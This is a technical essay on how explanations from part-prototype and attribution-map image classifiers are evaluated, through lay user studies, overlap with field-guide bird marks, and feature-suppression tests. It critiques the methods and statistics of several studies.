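A model can do well on one measure and badly on another. In one comparison, people accepted 95 per cent of a model's prototypes as good patches but found only 43 per cent of its matches convincing.

### Six studies

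HIVE (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations), published by Kim, Meister and colleagues in 2022, was one of the first of these experiments. It included two part-prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. Participants rated how similar prototypes were to their matches, judged whether predictions were right, and tried to work out which class the model had chosen.

In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) had 15 people play a game of "Guess who?" with prototypes from the same two models. The researchers inspected bird prototypes themselves but left birds out of the game because telling the species apart takes expert knowledge. The game instead used ten classes from ImageNet-30, a general collection of photographs with classes such as snowmobile.

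Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) later made a broader comparison in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*. It covers six part-prototype models and ACE, a method that finds recurring image segments without classifying anything.

The three most recent studies each tested a new method and were run by its designers. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) presents YoursProtoP, which lets a user split a prototype that mixes two things. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains an existing classifier with prototypes made by an image generator, so the user sees an invented bird instead of a patch of a real photograph. *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that learns 1,024 part prototypes without class labels and describes each image with at most 16 of them.

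The table gives the scale of the five studies after HIVE.

| Study | Participants | Pictures | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinhamahapatra and colleagues | 15 | Ten general classes | Guess the class; judge whether prototypes are useful and redundant |
| Davoodi and colleagues | Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, number not reported | Birds, cars, cats and dogs | Compare prototypes; compare matches; predict the model's answer |
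| Michalski and colleagues | 54, recruited through Prolific | Birds, cars, pets (18 people each) | Find and split mixed prototypes |
| Borycki and colleagues | Unpaid, number not reported | Birds, ImageNet | Three five-point ratings and three choices between explanations |
| Pardyl and colleagues | 120, recruited through Clickworker | Birds, cars, animals and objects with labelled parts | Rate consistency; find the matching part in a new image |

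People who do paid tasks online may click at random to finish sooner. To guard against this, Davoodi and colleagues required workers to get all seven items of a qualification test right before the comparison tasks. In the main task, they chose the answers to two of every ten items in advance and excluded workers who failed them. They also had three people judge each set of ten. Because workers had to agree with the researchers about what a good patch looks like in order to take part, the results may partly reflect the researchers' own taste.

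### Whether a prototype shows one thing

Davoodi and colleagues showed people two prototypes from different models and asked which was better. Their instructions defined a good patch as one that contains relevant and identifying parts of the subject and nothing else. In the first round, which covered 1,104 pairs, people had to choose one of the two. A forced choice ranks the models but cannot show whether any of them is good, so a second round, with 1,304 new pairs, also allowed the answers "both" and "none".

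They ran two similar rounds on how well prototypes resemble their matches, and a final test in which people predicted the model's answer. The table shows the final test and the rounds with "both" and "none".

| Method | Prototype accepted | Match accepted | Answer predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| TesNet | 95.2% | 43.0% | 92.9% |
| ProtoTree | 89.6% | 35.0% | Not tested |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5% | 40.4% | 96.0% |
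| ProtoPool | 61.1% | 31.7% | 48.8% |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3% | 35.0% | 89.9% |
| ACE | 53.3% | 30.6% | Not tested |
| SPARROW | 51.8% | 36.7% | 85.4% |

TesNet, which trains the prototypes of each class to differ from one another, ranked first for prototype quality in both rounds. The same three methods followed in the same order both times, which suggests that the ranking did not depend much on the particular pairs. SPARROW came last in the second round, although its training includes terms meant to make prototypes coherent.

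These percentages pool birds, cars, and cats and dogs, so they give no separate result for birds. The question was also easy to satisfy. Participants had to imagine someone pointing at the marked region and saying "This is an image of a bird" because of that part, so an eye or a foot would qualify whichever of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011 the image showed.

ProtoTree's score of 89.6 per cent is surprising, because it had the lowest purity of the four models that Nauta and colleagues compared. Much of the discrepancy probably arises because purity is calculated from a prototype's ten best-matching patches, whereas these participants saw one picture per prototype. A single patch can clearly show a wing even if the same prototype matches a head in another photograph.

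Michalski and colleagues showed participants each prototype's ten patches together and asked whether they could split them into at least two distinct groups. They counted the prototype as inconsistent if the participant said yes. Participants said yes for 91.7 per cent of the bird prototypes they saw, 86.1 per cent of the car prototypes and 70.6 per cent of the pet prototypes.

A program first searched the model, a PIP-Net, for prototypes whose patches fell into clearly separate clusters, and each participant saw only the ten with the greatest separation. These figures therefore show that people usually agree with the program that these extreme cases are mixed, not that nine in ten of all prototypes are. The question also encourages people to split prototypes, since a viewer can nearly always find some difference among ten photographs.

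Participants who called a prototype inconsistent then labelled each of its patches as concept A, concept B or something else. YoursProtoP duplicated the prototype and retrained one copy on the A patches and the other on the B patches, while the rest of the network stayed fixed. In one bird example, it split a prototype that had mixed heads with wings. Participants compared each new set of patches with the old one, and for birds they called the new set more consistent 88.3 per cent of the time.

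The study lacks a control for that last figure. The screen told participants that the new set came from their own classification, which gave them a reason to approve of it. A random split, presented in the same words, would have shown how much of the 88.3 per cent came from the wording. The purity results give some independent support. Purity on the ten bird prototypes rose from 0.84 to 0.90 when the program chose the groups itself, with no loss of accuracy.

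Participants agreed with one another on 89 per cent of the labels for birds, 87 per cent for cars and 50 per cent for pets. The figure for pets is about what two people would reach by assigning A and B at random. Michalski and colleagues suggest that the pet prototypes may have mixed more than two things.

In the DisParQ study, Pardyl and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how consistently a prototype captured the same part. Participants then saw a new image with four marked regions and picked the one that the prototype corresponded to. They rated DisParQ's prototypes significantly more consistent than those of PIP-Net and of CFM, a method that names its visual concepts with words. They also picked the correct region more often with DisParQ's prototypes.

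| Method | Right region chosen | Share who knew, if the rest guessed |
|---|---|---|
| DisParQ | 69% | 59% |
| PIP-Net | 60% | 47% |
| CFM | 53% | 37% |

The last column applies a simple correction for the 25 per cent accuracy that guessing would produce. If this correction is right, about two answers in five came from people who did not understand what the prototype represented, even with the best of the three methods.

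The region test is stronger evidence than the rating. Participants can call ten patches consistent because they are all brown, but they need some idea of what the patches share to find it in a new picture. The ranking also agrees with the purity scores that Pardyl and colleagues computed for the three methods on birds. With only three methods, this is weak evidence that purity can stand in for lay opinion, and ProtoTree's result is evidence against this.

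### Disagreement about similarity

A part-prototype model's explanation depends on the claim that two patches look alike. In HIVE's similarity test, people compared prototypes with their matches. Elhadri and colleagues describe the result as a clear misalignment between human and model judgement. They reproduce an example in which ProtoTree gave similarity scores between 0.960 and 0.993 to matches that a person might not find similar at all.

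Davoodi and colleagues found the same problem in all seven methods. Participants saw two prototypes from different methods, each next to the region it had matched, and chose the pair that was conceptually closer. The researchers used the prototypes that mattered most to each decision, because a minor one might not be present in the photograph. TesNet won 71.9 per cent of its comparisons. ProtoPNet won 64.5 per cent, more than several models designed to improve on it.

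In a round of 1,984 comparisons where people could also answer "both" or "none", no method had more than 43.0 per cent of its matches accepted. These rates may be slightly too low, because the instructions were still to select the closer pair, so a fairly good match could go unaccepted if the other was better. But this can't explain most of the result. In the comparison of ProtoPNet with Deformable ProtoPNet, for instance, the two acceptance rates add up to only 74.7 per cent, so people must have answered "none" at least a quarter of the time.

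The way these models classify helps to explain the disagreement. Davoodi and colleagues point out that a model can classify a photograph correctly if the right class's prototype is closer to the photograph than the other classes' prototypes are, even if it is not close in absolute terms.

In an invented model, each species has one prototype with a weight of 1, and similarity is calculated with ProtoPNet's formula, with ε set to 0.0001. A photograph of a reed warbler has a squared distance of 0.58 from the reed warbler prototype, which gives a similarity of 1.0. Its squared distance from every other species' prototype is 2.86, which gives a similarity of 0.3. The model correctly classifies the bird as a reed warbler, although a perfect match would have scored 9.21. A person who sees the photograph's patch beside the prototype's may reasonably say that they look nothing alike.

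Real models behave this way when they have few prototypes. Davoodi and colleagues trained TesNet on seven classes of cats, dogs and related animals, with one prototype per class. It reached about 88 per cent accuracy, but its prototypes looked very little like the regions they matched. An explanation with fewer prototypes is easier to read, but each prototype has to cover more variety, so the matches may look worse.

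Some of the disagreement may come from how the prototypes are displayed rather than from the model. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues examined a ProtoPNet prototype that showed the neck of a rusty blackbird. In the closest test photographs, the strongest match was on the eyes, the beak or the neck. They attribute this variation to enlarging the coarse similarity map. For a related reason, Davoodi and colleagues replaced ProtoPNet's rectangles with outlines of the area where the map exceeded 70 per cent, but these outlines still depended on the map lining up correctly with the photograph.

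The similarity can also change when a person would see no change in the bird. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of ProtoPNet's three closest prototypes belonged to other species. When they rotated the same photograph by 25 degrees, one of the three closest was a patch of background from a photograph of another species. Neither alteration changed ProtoTree's decisions.

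A lay participant can report that two patches look different but cannot tell which of these causes is responsible. A participant may also be wrong to object. If the model compares the texture of two feathers and the participant compares their colours, the match can look poor even though the textures are similar.

The studies also differ in how they collect opinions about similarity. HIVE used graded ratings, and Davoodi and colleagues object that people disagree about what each grade means. Asking participants to choose between two pairs avoids this problem, but it only ranks the pairs unless the researcher adds options such as "none". Borycki and colleagues returned to five-point scales for three questions about ProDG: how similar the prototype is to the photograph, whether its features are visible there, and whether a row of prototypes is coherent. They do not report the average ratings,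 so readers cannot conclude from these answers how good the prototypes are.

### Predicting the model's answer

Someone who understands how a classifier reached a decision should be able to work out what the decision was. Davoodi and colleagues tested this by showing participants a photograph with its ten most strongly activated prototypes, the matched regions and the relative strength of each match. They replaced the names of species and car models with numbers so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Participants had to say which number the classifier had chosen.

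Over 607 such explanations, participants predicted the answer correctly 96.0 per cent of the time for ProtoPNet, more than 85 per cent for three other models, and 48.8 per cent for ProtoPool. ProtoPool shares its prototypes between species, so each prototype came with three numbers instead of one, and participants had to work out which species the overlapping lists supported.

ProtoPool did worse than that figure suggests, because the researchers used only photographs for which the ten strongest prototypes were enough to reproduce the full model's decision. On the bird dataset, ProtoPool met this condition for 12 per cent of photographs. With 100 of its 202 prototypes, the share rose only to 39 per cent. For most bird photographs, then, the ten best matches would have given a reader an explanation that did not lead to the model's answer. Sharing prototypes makes the model smaller, but here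 it made individual decisions harder to follow.

The high scores for the other models are less impressive than they look, because participants could do the task without studying the pictures. If seven of the ten prototypes, including the strongest matches, carry the number 17, then 17 is the obvious answer. The instructions told participants to look at the numbers. A score of 96.0 per cent shows that people can read ProtoPNet's scoring sheet, but they may still have found most of its matches unconvincing.

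In the "Guess who?" game, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed participants only a class's prototypes and asked which of ten classes they belonged to. Participants were right 98 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 55 per cent with ProtoTree, where guessing would give 10 per cent. A ProtoTree explanation is a path through a decision tree, and the prototypes near the start of the path often have little to do with the final class.

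The same participants found only 27 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes and 20 per cent of ProtoTree's totally useful for identifying the class. This is compatible with the earlier result because ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per class. On average two or three of the ten were totally useful, and one picture of a whole snowmobile is enough to win the game. The 27 per cent also excludes prototypes that participants considered partly useful.

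The 98 per cent result is unlikely to carry over to birds, because the ten classes were easy to tell apart, while many of the 200 species in CUB-200-2011 differ in small details. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found that five of the ten western grebe prototypes showed the neck. These would suggest a bird with a white neck, which narrows the choice but does not identify the species. With 15 participants, the study is also too small for fine comparisons.

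In ProDG's version of the task, participants chose between an explanation generated from the class names that activated the model most strongly and one generated from random class names. They picked the first 73 per cent of the time on ImageNet. Borycki and colleagues report lower accuracy on birds, which they attribute to the similarity of the species.

They compare the 73 per cent with 57 per cent for EPIC and 59 per cent for InfoDisent, two earlier methods that take prototypes from real images. The comparison is doubtful because the standard deviations, 0.5 for EPIC and 0.15 for InfoDisent, must describe different things, perhaps single answers for EPIC and averages for InfoDisent. Single right-or-wrong answers with an average of 0.59 cannot have a standard deviation as low as 0.15.

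Another ProDG result is self-contradictory. Participants also ranked the three methods by how faithfully each seemed to reflect the model's decision. ProDG had the best average rank at 1.85, followed by InfoDisent at 1.95 and EPIC at 2.20. Borycki and colleagues report a significant difference between ProDG and InfoDisent but none between ProDG and EPIC. Their test applies the same threshold to every difference in average rank, so if a difference of 0.10 is significant, a difference of 0.35 must be too.

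### Spotting a wrong answer

Of the four questions, this one comes closest to how a birder might use an explanation, which is to check the model. HIVE tested it by showing people a prediction with its explanation and asking whether they thought the prediction was right. Kim and colleagues concluded that explanations encouraged trust even in wrong predictions, and did not differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell which predictions were right.

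None of the other five studies tested this directly, but the similarity results from Davoodi and colleagues suggest why it is difficult. They trained ProtoPNet until it was at least 70 per cent accurate, and people accepted about 40 per cent of its most important matches. If both figures hold for the same photographs, at least 30 per cent of the model's decisions were right but came with a match that looked wrong. A person who rejected every unconvincing match would therefore reject many correct identifications.

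A lay participant can just as easily make the opposite error and accept a wrong label. Suppose a model labels a reed warbler as a marsh warbler and shows the bird's pale leg next to that of a marsh warbler from its training set. The legs look alike, so a lay participant has good reason to accept the label. Someone who knows the two species could notice the long bill, which the explanation leaves out, and reject the label.

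HIVE's result does not show that prototypes would fail to help experts find errors, because lay participants have almost nothing except the explanation to go on, while experts can compare it with their own identification of the bird. Experts might do much better, or they might ignore the explanation and rely on their own identification. An experiment with lay participants cannot show which would happen.

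### What lay participants can judge

Lay participants can judge visual coherence, meaning whether a set of patches shows one thing and whether two patches look alike. The 89 per cent agreement on bird patches supports this, as does the success rate in finding matching regions. Judging whether a mark is diagnostic is a different task, because the answer depends on birds that are not in the picture.

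A prototype that shows the folded wing of a marsh warbler makes the limit clear. The relevant feature is primary projection, which is longer in marsh warblers than in reed warblers.

| Judgement | What it requires | Lay participant |
|---|---|---|
| All ten patches show a wing | Ordinary vision | Yes |
| The patch resembles the matched region | Ordinary vision | Yes |
| The projection is nearly as long as the exposed tertials | Knowing which feathers to compare | After instruction, if the photograph is good |
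| This projection favours marsh over reed warbler | Knowing both species | Only with reference material |
| The mark is reliable enough for this bird | Knowing how it varies with age, wear and viewing angle | No |

Reference pictures can change what novices are able to judge. With photographs of a chipping sparrow and an American tree sparrow, a novice can see that their eye stripes differ in colour. But two photographs do not show how much each species varies. A novice who compared a pale-legged marsh warbler with a dark-legged reed warbler might call leg colour diagnostic without knowing how often young marsh warblers also have darker legs.

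The researchers knew about this limit and designed their studies around it. Davoodi and colleagues say that participants need to know what a bird is but not how to distinguish the species. They criticise HIVE for using species labels to assess prototypes without evidence that its participants knew the 200 species. These choices are sensible for studying coherence, but they mean that a high score in such a study doesn't show whether the patch would help someone identify the bird.

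ProDG's image generator may also draw a plausible bird with the wrong marks. Lay participants could rate such a picture as clear and coherent even if no real bird had that combination of features. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may struggle with subjects it has not learned well, and that specialised fields would need their own generators.

Lay people and experts could also disagree about which prototypes are coherent. A newcomer might split a set of wing patches into bright and dull groups, while an ornithologist would see the same feather pattern in sun and shade. If YoursProtoP retrained the model on the newcomer's groups, it would replace one useful prototype with two that differ only in lighting. Michalski and colleagues present their method as a way to tailor explanations to individual users, and the 18 people who sorted the birds came from the general public.

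### The case for lay samples

The obvious reason to recruit lay participants is cost. Elhadri and colleagues note that researchers regard evaluation by domain experts on real tasks as the best approach but rarely do it because it takes so much money and effort. Michalski and colleagues paid participants £12.84 an hour, which came to £1.28 to £2.14 each. All 54 together cost about £69 to £116 before platform fees.

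In the bird part of that study, 18 people each made about 120 decisions in an average of 6 minutes and 9 seconds. This produced nearly 2,200 decisions for about £24, with about three seconds spent on each. Three seconds is enough to see whether two patches show the same part, but would be very little time for comparing feather lengths.

Large samples matter because differences between models can be small. In the region test, for example, the figures were 69 per cent for DisParQ and 60 per cent for PIP-Net. A researcher would need about 440 independent answers per model to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Five ornithologists who each judged 20 prototypes per model would supply 100 answers per model, enough to detect a gap of about 18 percentage points. Having the same people judge both models can reduce the number needed, but many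 answers from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, which is a disadvantage of a small panel.

Even a fairly large lay study can have too few answers for precise results once they are divided into subgroups. Davoodi and colleagues collected 1,104 forced choices between prototypes from seven methods. Each method appeared in about 315 comparisons, which gives a margin of error of roughly 5 or 6 percentage points. Each pair of methods had about 53 comparisons on average, with a margin of nearly 14 points. Dividing those again by dataset, to get a result for birds alone, would leave fewer than 20 comparisons per pair.

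Lay participants are well suited to screening prototypes for coherence before experts see them. A PIP-Net can have 495 bird prototypes, which is too many for a few ornithologists to review, and they would spend much of their time on patches that any careful viewer could see were mixed. Screening should mark doubtful prototypes rather than delete them, since background patches can help someone looking for faults.

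## Comparing model features with the marks experts use

Lay participants cannot say which marks are diagnostic, but field guides list them, so a researcher can bring expert knowledge into an evaluation without recruiting experts. Someone outlines the listed marks in photographs, and a program measures how closely the regions in an explanation match the outlines. This gives a computed score like purity, but with labels for specific marks, such as a white throat patch, and not just body parts.

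In *Less Is More*, Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) made this comparison using bird photographs. They tested attribution maps from an ordinary classifier, not a part-prototype model, but the same measurement works for prototypes because a prototype's similarity map also highlights a region of the image.

### Measuring the overlap

The measure is intersection over union (IoU), this time between a map and an outline instead of two boxes:

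IoU = area inside both the map and the outline / area inside at least one of them

A perfect match scores 1, and regions that do not overlap score 0. An attribution map assigns a value to every pixel, so the program counts the pixels above a threshold as inside the region. Kondapaneni and colleagues tried several thresholds on a held-out set of photographs and kept the best one for each method and species. For the white-crowned sparrow, the best threshold on a scale from 0 to 255 was 25 for their own method and 200 for Grad-CAM, an older method. A single threshold for all methods would have disadvantaged some of them.

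An explanation can contain many maps. For each mark, the score uses only the map that fits best:

score(mark) = max over maps of IoU(map above the threshold, outline of the mark)

The final figure is the average over the photographs of that species.

The same error lowers IoU more for a small mark than for a large one. Suppose an eye stripe measures 25 by 8 pixels (200 in all) and a map covers it with a margin of 5 pixels on every side. The map then covers 35 by 18 pixels (630 in all), so the IoU is 200/630, or 0.32. The same margin around a belly of 100 by 80 pixels gives an IoU of 8,000/9,900, or 0.81.

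A coarse grid makes this worse. Each ProtoPNet location corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels. If the program marks the whole square, a 200-pixel eye stripe inside it cannot score above 200/1,024, or about 0.20, however well the prototype has learned the stripe.

### Five species from an online guide

Kondapaneni and colleagues chose five species that people often misidentify, according to the wildlife-recording website iNaturalist: the Bohemian waxwing, cedar waxwing, song sparrow, white-crowned sparrow and white-throated sparrow. They used 60 photographs of each from CUB-200-2011. They took two to four marks per species from the All About Birds guide because they considered the dataset's own labels for body parts and attributes insufficient to separate such similar species.

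They then paid an experienced annotator $125 to outline every visible mark, pixel by pixel, and told the annotator not to guess where hidden marks might be. They checked the outlines on each photograph and asked for corrections. They approved the outlines before testing any explanation method, so they could not adjust them to suit their own method.

Kondapaneni and colleagues used marks from the guide instead of having ornithologists rate the output. They say that ornithologists are the right people to assess a network that performs at expert level on such a task, but using the guide let them repeat the evaluation across many methods and photographs. Their results therefore show whether the maps fall on listed marks, but not whether an ornithologist would find the maps helpful.

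The results may also not describe the network's behaviour on new photographs. CUB-200-2011 has only about 60 photographs per species, so the 300 must include many that the network saw in training, and Kondapaneni and colleagues averaged the scores over all the images of a species.

### Condensing 300 maps into ten

The classifier was a ResNet-34, a standard convolutional network, which correctly identified 81.8 per cent of test photographs across all 200 species. To explain it, Kondapaneni and colleagues started from concept relevance propagation (CRP), which traces a prediction back through one neuron at a time and draws a separate map for each. This would give about 8,000 maps for a single photograph.

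Their own method, Discovering Conceptual Network Explanations (DCNE), reduces this number. It keeps the maps of the 300 neurons that are most relevant for the species and arranges them in a table M, with one row per map and one column per pixel. It then approximates M as the product of two smaller tables:

M ≈ W × H

Each of H's ten rows is a new map. W contains the weights that combine these maps into approximations of the original 300. No number in H or W can be negative, so the maps can add to one another but cannot cancel.

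DCNE also groups maps across photographs of the same species. It compares each new map with the 300 neuron maps from the same photograph, which gives a list of 300 similarities, and a clustering program groups the maps with similar lists. Two maps of a wing stripe should have similar lists because the same neurons should respond to the stripe wherever it appears. Comparing the maps pixel by pixel would not work, because they look different if one bird faces left and the other faces right. Each group shows one feature in several photographs, much as a prototype's best-matching patches do.

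Kondapaneni and colleagues compared DCNE with the 300 CRP maps (CRP-300) and with the maps of only the ten most relevant neurons (CRP-10). They also included FullGrad and three methods from the class activation mapping (CAM) family: Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and XGradCAM. These four methods usually explain a prediction with a single map, so the researchers used one map per convolutional layer for each method to make the comparison fairer.

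### Results by mark

CRP-300 had the highest average IoU, and DCNE came second with one-thirtieth as many maps. CRP-10 did significantly worse on every mark, and many of its ten maps highlighted the same feature. The table covers the marks that Kondapaneni and colleagues discuss individually.

| Species | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cedar waxwing | White undertail | Low IoU for every method |
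| Cedar waxwing | Yellow belly | DCNE better than CRP-300 |
| Bohemian waxwing | White wing stripes | Generally found, but DCNE split them between two maps |
| White-crowned sparrow | Brown-striped head | DCNE better than CRP-300 |
| White-crowned sparrow | Orange beak and black-striped crown | One group of DCNE maps covered both |
| White-throated sparrow | Black head stripes | One group of DCNE maps matched them well |
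| White-throated sparrow | White throat patch | Fairly low IoU; a CAM method better than CRP-300 |
| Song sparrow | Whitish moustache stripe | Fairly low IoU; a CAM method better than CRP-300 |

Some of CRP-300's advantage comes from the scoring rule. A method with 300 maps has 300 chances to fit each outline, and one may fit by luck. Kondapaneni and colleagues acknowledge that more maps would probably raise the score, but they report no baseline from an untrained network, so it is unclear how much of the lead is due to chance.

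For most species, adding DCNE maps improved the overlap only up to about 25 maps, after which the overlap fell. The extra maps may have divided the marks into pieces.

The rule also ignores any map that matches nothing. If one of ten maps fits a waxwing's belly and the other nine show twigs, the belly gets the same score as if the other nine showed useful marks, though a birder would see a large difference between the two explanations. This matters for DCNE because some of its maps strongly highlighted the background.

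### A mark the model ignores

Every method had a low IoU for the cedar waxwing's white undertail. Kondapaneni and colleagues infer that the network does not detect this mark. But it identified every cedar waxwing in the test set correctly, so it may not have needed the undertail.

The low score could have other causes. The undertail is small, so its IoU drops even when a map is only slightly too large. The network might also encode it together with another feature, a possibility that Kondapaneni and colleagues raise for all the low-scoring marks. A direct test would be to recolour the undertail in the photographs and see whether the network's score for cedar waxwing changes. If it did not, omitting the mark from the explanations would be correct.

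An explanation can thus be faithful and still omit a mark a birder would want to know. Someone learning to identify waxwings from these maps would not learn about the undertail, but an experienced birder checking the model's answer could look at it anyway.

### Marks split between maps or merged into one

The outline of a mark can have more than one part. Suppose a bird has two white wing stripes of 300 pixels each, and the annotator treats them as one mark of 600 pixels. One map covers exactly the first stripe, so its IoU is 300/600, or 0.5. A second map covers exactly the other stripe and also scores 0.5. The rule takes the better score and does not combine the maps, so the mark's score is 0.5, even though the two maps together match the outline perfectly. This happened with the Bohemian waxwing, although the real maps were less exact.

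Merging has a similar effect. If a sparrow's beak covers 200 pixels and its striped crown 600, a single map that covers exactly these two areas has an IoU of 200/800, or 0.25, with the beak and 0.75 with the crown. The map covers the whole beak, but the low score might suggest that the network nearly missed it.

Splitting is mostly harmless for a birder, because two patches that each show a wing stripe are easy to understand. But merging loses information, since a patch that contains both beak and crown does not show whether the network relies on the beak's colour, the crown's stripes or the combination.

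One way to deal with splitting is to score several features together. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for doing this with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites another network's vector as a new list of numbers, most of them zero. Each position in the list is a feature. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable thing, but "striped belly" might be split into one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

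The researchers compared features with the attribute labels in CUB-200-2011. They did not measure areas. They checked whether a feature was active in the same photographs that had the label, using the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

Their program picks the feature that best matches the label, sets aside the labelled photographs in which that feature is active, and looks for another feature to cover the rest. It stops when adding another feature no longer improves F1 or, in the main experiments, after three features.

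Suppose 100 photographs have the label "striped belly". One feature is active in 50 of them and in no others, which gives an F1 of 100/150, or 0.67. If a second feature is active in exactly the other 50, the two together have an F1 of 1. In the experiments, combinations of features consistently matched the labels better than single features did.

Combining features also makes chance matches more likely. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained autoencoders scored higher as the number of features grew, so they subtracted the untrained score from the trained one. The same correction would make the comparison between CRP-300 and DCNE easier to interpret.

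### A valid mark missing from the list

For each species, DCNE produced between 4 and 10 groups of maps, and only one or two of them aligned well with the annotated marks. One of the other groups showed the wings of white-throated sparrows. The annotator had not outlined any wing mark for this species, but the All About Birds guide mentions "two white wingbars on rich reddish brown wings". The network had apparently detected a real feature of the bird, but this did not raise the score.

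The list had only two to four marks per species, so it was bound to leave out some valid ones. A longer list would miss fewer but would still be incomplete, because the marks that identify a species depend on which other species it is being compared with. Researchers therefore need to look at the unmatched maps before they treat a low overlap as a failure.

Kondapaneni and colleagues saw the groups first and then searched the guide for text that fitted. This approach has its own risk, because a guide describes so much of a bird that a reader can probably find a sentence for almost any patch of it. Their reading of the wingbars is convincing because the mark is specific and visible. The check would be fairer if someone who knows the species wrote down all its acceptable marks before seeing any maps.

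### Background such as a perch

Another unmatched group, from the cedar waxwing, showed the branches the birds were sitting on. Kondapaneni and colleagues linked it to a passage in the guide about waxwings perching at the tips of thin branches to reach fruit.

The evidence for this interpretation is weak. Many birds perch on branches, and the network may have learned a background that happened to be common in these photographs. Thin branches would count as evidence for a cedar waxwing only if they appeared more often with that species than with the birds it resembles. A researcher would also have to replace the branches and check whether the network's classification changed.

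Experts use habitat to identify birds, so a classifier isn't always wrong to use the background. But an expert can ignore a misleading habitat when the plumage is clear, while a classifier may give the background the same weight in every photograph.

### One prototype shown through several patches

Even a patch that fits an expert mark perfectly does not show which aspect of the mark the model uses. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with ProtoConcepts, which modifies existing part-prototype models to show each prototype through several training patches. If the patches have different shapes but the same shade of blue, a viewer can infer that the model uses colour rather than shape.

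ProtoConcepts replaces the single prototype vector with a ball around a central point, and similarity stops rising once a patch's vector is inside the ball:

similarity = the smaller of log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)) and log((r + 1) / (r + ε))

Here d is the distance to the centre and r is the radius. Every training patch inside the ball has the same similarity, so the model can show any of them as the prototype. A very large ball would include patches with unrelated content. Accuracy hardly changed in most comparisons. With one network, it was 77.9 per cent for the modified ProtoPNet and 78.0 per cent for the original.

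For the male ruby-throated hummingbird, the original ProtoPNet matched a patch with a red throat, the mark that *The Sibley Guide to Birds* uses to separate males from females. The modified model showed several patches for the corresponding prototype, with red or grey on the throats. Ma and colleagues concluded that this prototype might represent something broader, including the grey head and the transition to the white breast. An expert who saw only the red-throated patch could easily have concluded that the model was using a known mark. However, the two models were trained separately, so the original prototype may not have been equally broad.

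Ma and colleagues also ran an online study with lay participants, who saw explanations for the model's two most likely species in each of ten photographs and chose which species the model had predicted. They were right 62.1 per cent of the time with ProtoConcepts and 51.5 per cent with ProtoPNet, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This suggests that additional patches make the model's answer easier to work out. Ma and colleagues made the comparison with the Sibley guide themselves by discussing selected examples, and did not compute any overlap with outlined marks.

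### Outlines drawn by experts on sound pictures

Overlap scores also work for sound, where the outline surrounds part of a spectrogram. *An Expert-in-the-Loop Toolbox for Explainable AI in Animal Communication* (2025) applies the approach to models that recognise individual capuchin monkeys by their calls. Domain experts, rather than a hired annotator working from a guide, make the annotations.

Experts label the spectrogram pixel by pixel in a web interface, which can also suggest regions automatically. They can then play the sounds inside and outside the labelled region separately, which is a useful check because the two parts can be hard to judge by eye. If an expert can still hear the distinctive part of the call outside the region, the region is too small.

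The toolbox compares these labels with attribution maps on three measures: spatial overlap, ranking quality and distributional similarity. A ranking measure can check, without a threshold, whether the labelled pixels tend to have higher values than the rest. A distributional measure can compare how importance is spread across the whole picture. Using several measures makes it less likely that one arbitrary choice, such as the threshold, will decide which explanation method scores best.

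A similar interface could help with bird calls, but outlines alone would not capture everything an expert hears. The rhythm of a song depends on the gaps between notes as well as the notes, so it is not obvious which pixels an expert should label.

### Testing whether the matched feature affects the answer

A feature can match an expert mark without influencing the model's decision. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) tests for this influence by suppressing individual features and observing the effect on the prediction.

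In one example, a classifier built on CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text, labelled a photograph as a blue jay. The researchers selected the bird's wing, and their program found the strongest sparse-autoencoder features there, along with other pictures in which those features were strong. From these pictures, they interpreted one feature as "blue feathers". They reduced it, converted the features back into the network's vectors, and ran the rest of the classifier. The prediction shifted from blue jay towards Clark's nutcracker, which they describe as a similar bird without the blue plumage.

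An autoencoder never reproduces the original vectors exactly, and this error could change the prediction. Stevens and colleagues therefore recorded the error before changing the feature and added it back afterwards, so any difference in the output must come from the change to the feature.

The result shows that the feature contributed to this answer. It does not prove that "blue feathers" fully describes the feature, because one that combined blue with a certain feather texture could have had the same effect. The evidence for birds is also qualitative. Stevens and colleagues present examples they found by hand and do not report how often suppression changed the answer as expected.

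Suppressing a prototype in ProtoPNet is simpler, because the explanation already lists its contribution. In the invented warbler example, setting the weight of the pale-leg prototype to zero lowers the marsh warbler's score from 9.37 to 4.65, below the reed warbler's 5.21, so the answer changes. This confirms that the prototype mattered, but checking that it represents a pale leg requires changing the photograph.

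Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, while keeping the bird's pose, background and other attributes the same. They checked the edits with an automatic attribute predictor and removed failures by hand. The resulting image pairs cover 45 attributes.

Their score is the average change in the features matched to the added attribute, minus the average change in those matched to the removed one. The change is +1 if a set of features switches on and −1 if it switches off. Suppose the "spotted" features switch on in 60 of 100 pairs and the "plain" features switch off in 40, with no change in the remaining pairs. The score is then 0.6 − (−0.4) = 1.0, out of a possible 2.

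For birds, autoencoders that matched the labels better also tended to respond better to the edits. But in one type of autoencoder, which keeps only the 32 strongest features for each image, the match with the labels mostly improved as the total number of features grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked much earlier and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes with several objects, the two scores were almost unrelated or moved in opposite directions, depending on how the researchers matched the features. A good match with human labels therefore cannot replace a test that changes the image.

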